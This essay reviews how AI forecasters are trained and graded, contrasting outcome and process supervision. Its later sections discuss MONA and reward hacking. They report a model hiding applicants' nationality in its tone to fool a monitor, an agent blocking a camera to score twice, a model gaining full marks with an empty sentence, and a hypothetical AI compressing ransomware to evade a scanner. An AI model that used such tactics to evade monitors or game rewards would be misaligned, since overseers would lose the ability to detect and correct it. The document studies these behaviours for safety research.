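Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score on that question, so better forecasts earned higher rewards. An answer without a readable probability earned −1, the worst possible reward. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it began to learn the outcomes themselves.

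The researchers later added 100,000 questions written by software. They tested the model on 1,265 Polymarket questions with later dates. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
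| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably at least ten times larger, though some of the trained model's lead may come from combining seven forecasts. Another version, trained on the same questions with a different algorithm, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 could be due to chance. Both versions were far less accurate than the betting market.

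### How a proper score came to reward overconfidence

When Turtel and colleagues used DeepSeek's standard training method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model described this as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000. On another question it wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1."

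The Brier score is proper, so it shouldn't encourage this. The researchers blamed the division by the group's standard deviation in DeepSeek's advantage formula. Suppose the true chance of an event is 90%, and the model writes two forecasts, 90% and 100%.

| | Chance | Reward for 90% | Reward for 100% | Advantage of 100%, undivided | Advantage of 100%, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.005 | +1 |
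| Event doesn't happen | 0.1 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.095 | −1 |
| Expected value | | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.005 | +0.8 |

Without the division, training favors the honest forecast of 90%. With it, the score depends on which forecast was closer, regardless of the size of the mistake. A first-place prize distorts a human forecasting contest in much the same way.

Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some of the model's reasoning then switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. The researchers added a scorer that lowered the reward for these faults and for a missing explanation, and could raise it for a good explanation. The final training therefore rewarded both outcome and process. In the larger training run with these safeguards, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and gibberish was rarer but still occurred.

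*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. The arithmetic above suggests a simpler cause, at least in this case, which is that training rewarded extreme forecasts and the model learned to make them. Extreme forecasts can also be correct, as most of the Canadian analysts' were. Turtel and colleagues describe the reasoning mainly through examples of failure, so it is hard to tell whether the reasoning improved along with the forecasts.

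### Questions with more than two answers

Yes-or-no questions are a noisy way to train reasoning, because a model that reasons badly will still often be right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used open-ended questions instead, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into 745,000 candidate questions, then filtered these to about 52,000.

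The model names an answer and gives the probability q that it is right. The Brier-type reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The reward is proper, but it gives a model little incentive to guess when it is unlikely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

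Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for a right answer. The 10% guess is then worth 0.11, and the best q is unchanged because the extra point doesn't depend on q. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without any loss on the Brier-type score. Rewarding right answers alone made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by giving every answer zero confidence.

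The final model had only 8 billion parameters, but it got a better Brier-type score than a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on 302 questions from May to August 2025. It also became better calibrated on standard tests of factual knowledge and science, which is decent evidence that it had learned something general about its own uncertainty. But Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts, the kind intelligence agencies write, because "it is unclear how to grade these".

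Later systems let the model do its own research. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment where a model searches for information on new questions every day and earns its reward when the events resolve. The company UniPat AI also trains on live questions, but it rewards the forecasting process according to a rubric. *FutureWorld* objects that a rubric adds an indirect step between the reward and the goal of accuracy. Chang and colleagues' tournament lends this some support, but it tested people. A better test would be to train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with each reward. Outsiders have much of what they would need, because the models and data from Chandak and colleagues and from *Future-as-Label* (2026) are public.

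### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. The main comparison is ForecastBench, a continuing test on events that haven't happened yet. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Earlier that year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity in November.

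The human scores date from 2024, and the superforecasters and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. The objection is fair, although the company has a commercial interest in human forecasters.

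A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best people still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

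High accuracy doesn't always require good reasoning. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored nearly all of them.

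An analyst's readers also ask what will happen if they act. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers such conditional questions one of the main remaining tests for AI forecasters. If a government never imposes sanctions, a forecast of their effects is hard to score, whether an AI or a human analyst made it.

### Traps in testing on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often backtest models, which means testing them on questions that have already resolved. The main danger is that the model already knows the answers. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by asking models about past events without giving them any news. GPT-5.4 was right on 69.2% of 120 questions, but on only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its training data ended. It was therefore right on about 83% of the other 65. Those questions may have been somewhat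 easier, but memory is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

Search results can also reveal the answer, because news sites update old articles and search engines rank pages using later information. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* describes a system whose developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. At that rate, a model that reads 20 results per question would see at least one leak on about 28% of questions if leaks occur independently. Chandak and colleagues used a fixed archive of news instead of live search, and excluded articles from the last month before a question resolved.

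Forecasting questions sometimes contain their own answers. When Chandak and colleagues had a model write questions from news articles, over 40% of the selected questions included the answer word for word, even though the instructions forbade it. Training on such questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the leaked answer. Wen and Gui, in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, masked the past events in their test but concede that this controls leakage only partly.

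A tester can also give away answers by choosing questions with hindsight. Suppose that in December 2026 someone collects resolved questions, including "Will Arvenia close the Kessel crossing before 2029?" That question could have resolved by then only if the crossing had closed, so a model that always answers "yes" to such questions will score well. Turtel and colleagues prevented this by keeping only test questions that were originally due to close before the team built the set. Questions written from news articles have a subtler form of this problem. Asking who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July reveals that a change is coming, which was itself worth forecasting.

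Even a test without leaks can exaggerate how much evidence it provides if many outcomes depend on the same events. If questions come in clusters of m, and score differences within a cluster have a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 questions would be worth about 340. The margins of error would nearly double, and the trained model's lead over o1 would no longer be statistically significant. The true correlation is unknown. Live tests have this problem too, since one election or market crash can settle dozens of open questions.

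### Grading an AI's reasoning and its forecast together

Developers usually grade AI-written forecasts with a rubric and a second model. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a language model marked forecasts from 1 to 5 on their choice of sources, use of evidence, synthesis of that evidence, recognition of uncertainty, and whether the probability followed from the reasoning. For the Kessel forecast, the synthesis mark would depend on how well the writer weighed the order to customs staff against the possibility of road repairs. People marked 170 of the study's forecasts with the same rubric, and their average marks were within half a point of the model's. That is close, but the three middle models below differ by less than half a point.

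| Model | Average rubric mark | Mark for synthesis | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.19 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 2.93 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 2.29 | 0.219 |

The average mark and the Brier score rank the same models best and worst but order the other three differently. Their rank correlation is 0.7, and a random ordering of five models would produce a correlation at least that high 12% of the time. The marks also cover only 100 events, while the Brier scores cover 1,367. Comparing averages can't show whether a model's better-argued forecasts are more accurate than its worse-argued ones. When Karvetski and colleagues had a model score human rationales, the scores were only weakly related to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

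Chi and colleagues compared process and outcome grades for the same forecasts. They gave each model a past date and articles published before it. In some runs, the model also had to diagram the events that would cause the outcome. A program with access to the outcome built its own diagram and list of sources, and the researchers measured how much of the model's work matched them.

When models both searched and drew diagrams, 62.6% of the sources behind right forecasts were on the hindsight list, compared with 48.0% of those behind wrong ones. The right forecasts also included slightly more of the five most important events (10.8% versus 8.0%). When models only searched, right and wrong forecasts had almost equally relevant sources. Accuracy was no better with the diagram (64.4%) than without it (68.8%). Chi and colleagues suspect that the models identified relevant causes but couldn't turn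 them into a good probability.

Some of the agreement between the grades may come from hindsight. If Arvenia closes the crossing, the program will collect articles about the order to customs staff and probably skip those about road repairs. A model that forecast closure will have cited the same articles, so it gets credit for its sources partly because it was right. The hindsight diagrams also contain mistakes. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked.

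*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It compared models that predicted quantities such as electricity demand and taxi trips, and found that those with better marks for reasoning also made smaller errors. But its reference reasoning was revised using the known outcomes until the resulting forecasts beat a simple baseline. The system that gathered background for that reasoning could also search for events during the forecast period.

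An agency would want to mark AI-written reports before the outcome is known and score their forecasts afterward, but none of these studies did that. Research on intelligence-style reports is even less advanced. The developers of the software that scores notes against ICD 203 have not yet compared its scores with human marks or with what later happened.

### Explanations that didn't help

A good explanation may help readers decide how far to trust a forecast, even if it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using a statistical model that predicted one French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short explanations of the predictions, based on how much each input had contributed. In an earlier study, explanations by these two models had averaged 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for quality.

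The readers in the new study were also GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and no people took part. The two models made 2,730 judgments about 60 weeks of predictions, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes with only the data behind it.

| Task | Right without explanations | Right with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the prediction's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
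| Say how the prediction would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five past cases | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a sound prediction as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize a prediction from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The other results leave open whether explanations help, because the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit and its explanations mostly restated numbers that the judges could already see.

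The effect on confidence was small. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 when the judges saw an explanation. It rose almost as much, to 3.90, when they saw one written for a different week, so the presence of text may have mattered more than its content. In the first experiment, confidence was higher with text than with the same data alone, but the difference could have been chance. In two other experiments, confidence hardly rose.

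The result was more worrying when the researchers corrupted the data. They altered the household's past consumption so that the predictions were badly wrong for the season, and the explanations described the altered figures as if they made sense. By the study's estimates, an explanation roughly tripled the odds that a judge would call a prediction reliable, whether or not it was. The explanations seem to have made the judges more trusting in general without making them worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

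A test on ordinary cases could easily miss this. If 5% of predictions came from corrupted data, explanations would raise the judges' overall accuracy from about 92% to 94%, but would also raise the share of bad predictions they accepted from 70% to 85%. Lukassen and colleagues suggest warning readers about unusual data before showing them the explanation. They haven't tested whether the warning works, or whether human readers would be misled in the same way.

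## Which lessons carry over from analysts to AI

Some AI researchers favor process supervision mainly because they think it is safer, and would want it even if outcome supervision gave more accurate answers. Intelligence agencies made a similar bet about their analysts, so the evidence on analysts is a partial test of the bet about AI.

### The safety case for process supervision

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research lab that was working on AI for literature reviews, explains the idea with a telescope. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had seen it work, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought wants people to be able to trust AI systems for similar reasons. Developers would split a long job into short tasks that make sense on their own, then train the system on people's examples and judgments of each task.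 To find out whether iron supplements help, one part of the system might search for studies, another might check which were randomized trials, and a third might summarize those that passed.

Ought expects that supervising an AI's process would let people use it on questions whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. It also expects that the AI would have nothing to gain by tampering with an outcome measure, because it wouldn't be trained to raise one. Ought fears that a capable enough system trained on outcomes would eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions whenever that was easier than doing the job well.

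The argument needs three things to be true:

- People can recognize good steps.
- The written steps really produce the answer.
- Steps that people approve of stay good when training rewards a model for winning approval.

Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always do better on any single measure. Developers of image recognition and language software started with carefully structured systems and eventually replaced them with ones trained that way.

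### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Marking each step doesn't make training safe if the training method also credits a step for rewards that come later. The model can then learn steps that look acceptable and also set up a high score by cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to break this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. In simplified form, the two methods give a step this much credit:

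ordinary training: its own reward + all later rewards

MONA: its own reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens.

Suppose a model first writes the rules for settling a forecast about the Kessel crossing and then makes the forecast. Loose rules make the forecast easier to get right, but the overseer doesn't notice this and scores both loose and strict rules 0.7. The forecast then earns 1.0 under the loose rules and 0.5 under the strict ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.7 for loose rules and 1.2 for strict ones, so the model learns to write loose rules. Under MONA, the rules get 0.7 either way, so the model has no incentive to prefer loose ones, even though the overseer never notices the problem.

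Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on simulated loan applications. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. Another copy of the model monitored the rewriting and penalized any hint of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

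With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on applicants' nationality through its tone, in ways the monitor missed. It scored higher than should have been possible without that information, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English teacher, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The MONA-trained model got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and its performance didn't change when the researchers switched the applicants' nationalities.

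The monitor probably didn't cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but weak evidence that monitoring causes a model to use them.

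### What MONA costs in performance

A model trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximize that reward. The second model may earn the extra reward by cheating, or by using good strategies that no overseer understands. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that an overseer would hardly have approved in advance, since top players took it for a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant.

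MONA can still improve on human experts. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible step, the ideal MONA-trained model does at least as well as the expert. But they advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking before it did serious harm. AI has become much more capable since then, so that advice may not hold for long.

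Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a less reliable overseer. In a small grid world, a model should push one box into a hole, but can score twice by first blocking a camera. In the original team's data, the model cheated this way 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the model again never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time.

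That figure is a poor estimate of how much MONA reduces performance, because Heath trained the model for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The model may have learned too little to do the task well or to cheat, so the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

### The case for outcome supervision

AlphaGo's move also supports rewarding outcomes, since nobody had to understand the move to reward the win. The computer scientists David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton make this case in an essay excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that rewards based on human judgment usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a model can't discover strategies that its graders undervalue. DeepSeek's researchers had the same worry and, according to *DeepSeek-R1*,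 skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked solutions.

Outcome supervision also needs no theory of good reasoning, because a developer only has to recognize a right answer. The best support for this from human forecasters is Chang and colleagues' tournament, where people graded on accuracy beat people graded on following a fairly good set of rules. But the tournament didn't test safety, since the volunteers were unlikely to harm anyone to improve their Brier scores.

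Tetlock and Mellers observe that people tend to demand outcome grading from organizations they distrust. Critics of big companies want to see hiring figures, and critics of public schools want test scores, because they suspect that official procedures are a facade. Ought distrusts powerful AI systems but asks for process supervision, because it worries that an AI system will do anything that raises its score, whereas a school's critics worry that teachers will do too little.

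### How the safety case fares against the evidence on analysts

People recognize good reasoning only moderately well. Tradecraft marks from a single trained grader are unreliable, and ratings of rationales in the forecasting tournament hardly predicted which forecasts would be accurate. Karvetski and colleagues' composite score did better, but mostly by identifying the weakest forecasts. Catching weak work may be enough for safety, because an overseer mainly has to reject dangerous steps rather than find the best one. However, none of these studies tested whether graders can spot dangerous steps, which may be harder to catch than careless ones.

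Overseers may also lack context. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. An AI designing an airplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel bolts. An overseer can see that the question is reasonable, but not that it is the one question among a thousand similar ones that would move the project forward. She might have to redo much of the work herself to know that. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a milder version of this problem, since its graders come from other divisions and may know little about a report's subject.

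Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough to judge. They add that an overseer can spend far more effort judging a step during training than would be practical later, and could even commission a research project. This should improve the grades but reduce the AI's performance. Byrnes suspects the loss could be so large that an advanced AI trained this way would accomplish nothing significant. His view depends on how he expects future AI to work, and he warns that it may not apply to language models.

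The second premise, that the written steps produce the answer, is doubtful for both people and models. An analyst can fill in a table of competing hypotheses after making up her mind. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, chess models trained on outcomes often did not choose the move their own analysis rated highest. Byrnes objects that each written step is the outcome of a hidden computation, which makes the term "process-based" almost a "shell game".

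His objection is a bigger problem for Ought's design than for MONA, because Ought wants to keep the hidden part of each step small. Under MONA, an AI could think out of sight for five hours, as long as it couldn't affect the outside world while doing so. The overseer would judge only the email it proposed to send, and wouldn't have to believe the AI's account of how it got there. That approach is less useful to a minister reading an intelligence report, who needs the reasoning to decide how far to trust the forecast.

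The premise that approved steps stay good under pressure has held up worst. In the tournament, people graded on process wrote more persuasive rationales but made less accurate forecasts. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a model got full marks from a step scorer by writing one empty sentence. Byrnes expects that under MONA, explanations would become more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, or even disinformation where the overseer couldn't check them.

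He still accepts that this is much less dangerous than rewarding an AI for gaining money or influence, since the AI would manipulate people only to get a high mark. So approval could become a poor measure of quality and still make training safer. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answer to every test. It also can't guarantee that a model won't develop long-term aims that the training never rewarded.

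### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers can score an AI on far more questions than any analyst will answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 scored answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. In the earlier example, telling two similar analysts apart took about 340 questions, or years of work. Luck is a major reason to grade analysts on process. It hardly matters in mathematics, but it still matters for rare and slow events. A thousand copies of a model can forecast whether Arvenia will go to war with Tolsk this decade, but they will all learn from the same outcome.

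Programs can also check many of a model's steps, including arithmetic, formal proofs and claims about chess positions. Human disagreement about tradecraft is therefore a poor guide to how well process supervision works in mathematics. It is a better guide for intelligence reports, because a program can confirm that an intercept contains the words a report quotes, but not that the official who wrote them was sincere.

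Training puts far more pressure on a model to score well than grading puts on an analyst. The Defense Intelligence Agency doesn't show tradecraft scores to individual authors, whereas training software adjusts a model after every batch of scores. Models will therefore probably learn to game their scores more than the evidence from analysts suggests.

MONA creates an incentive that no human employee has. Byrnes asks readers to imagine writing an email in the sincere belief that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will judge the email and send them to heaven or hell. When the world doesn't end, they shrug and believe the same thing about the next email. Even a lazy employee knows that the recipient may reply and that an appraisal is coming. An agency can't make its analysts this short-sighted, so experiments on accountability are weak evidence of how well MONA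 would work.

Finally, learning from bad outcomes requires letting some of them happen. If an action causes a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. This is a serious concern for an AI that acts in the world, though a minor one for a model that forecasts past events in a test.

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that is trained to make money using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner might catch the malicious code. But if developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

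### A hybrid for questions that resolve slowly

Process and outcome supervision are both hard to apply to questions that take years to resolve. One solution is to learn a process standard from questions that resolve quickly. Ought suggests a similar compromise for search engines, in which people decide which factors make a result trustworthy and user ratings determine how much each factor counts.

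Suppose an agency wants an AI to forecast whether Arvenia and Tolsk will sign a trade treaty by the end of 2031. It could proceed as follows:

1. Experts list good and bad habits of reasoning, such as citing past cases or ignoring the deadline.
2. The AI forecasts 2,000 questions that resolve within three months, and graders mark its rationales before anyone knows the outcomes.
3. A program weights each habit by how well it predicts accuracy, and the agency tests the weights on newer questions.
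4. The agency freezes the weights and uses the resulting score to train the AI on slow questions, including the one about the treaty.
5. As slow questions reach their deadlines, the agency compares the scores with the outcomes and revises the weights.

Nobody has tested this exact design, but there is some evidence for the first three steps. Karvetski and colleagues built a score in much the same way from human forecasts, and it worked almost as well on newer questions.

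The forecasting tournament's results are a reason for caution about the fourth step. The tournament's process score was also partly based on past accuracy, yet rewarding people on it produced worse forecasts than rewarding accuracy. However, the agency can't reward accuracy on a treaty question years before the deadline, and its realistic alternative is a checklist that nobody has compared with outcomes.

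The weights could fail because habits that work on short questions may not work on long ones. Predicting no change works well over three months, when little usually changes, but may work badly over five years. The agency could check for this by fitting the weights to short questions and testing them on old questions that took at least a year to resolve. Good results would be encouraging, though a year is still much shorter than five.

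The AI might also learn to imitate good habits once they earn a reward. To detect this, the agency could keep a copy of the model that it never trains on the score, and grade that copy's rationales too. If the score predicts accuracy for the untrained copy but not for the trained one, the training has probably taught the model to write what graders like.

Rechecking the score will be slow. The standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n for n independent questions, so a correlation of r is two standard errors from zero after about

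4/r²

questions. For a correlation of 0.19, which Karvetski and colleagues' score achieved on single forecasts, that is about 110 questions, or nearly three years if 40 slow questions reach their deadlines each year. Detecting that the correlation had fallen by half would take about 440 questions, or eleven years. As in tests on past events, early resolutions can mislead, so the agency should wait for each question's original deadline before including it in the check.

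Revising the weights also carries a safety risk. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The model went back to cheating by signaling nationality through tone. They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to approve the trick.

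The hybrid should be safer than that, because its weights come from earlier questions, not from the results of the step under review. But each revision of the weights puts more information about outcomes into the reward. If a phrase happens to accompany correct forecasts, the new weights could reward it even if nobody knows why. The agency could let outcomes change only the weights of habits that experts have approved, and exclude questions whose outcomes the AI could influence. Like MONA, this would give up some accuracy, because it would rule out methods that work but nobody can explain.
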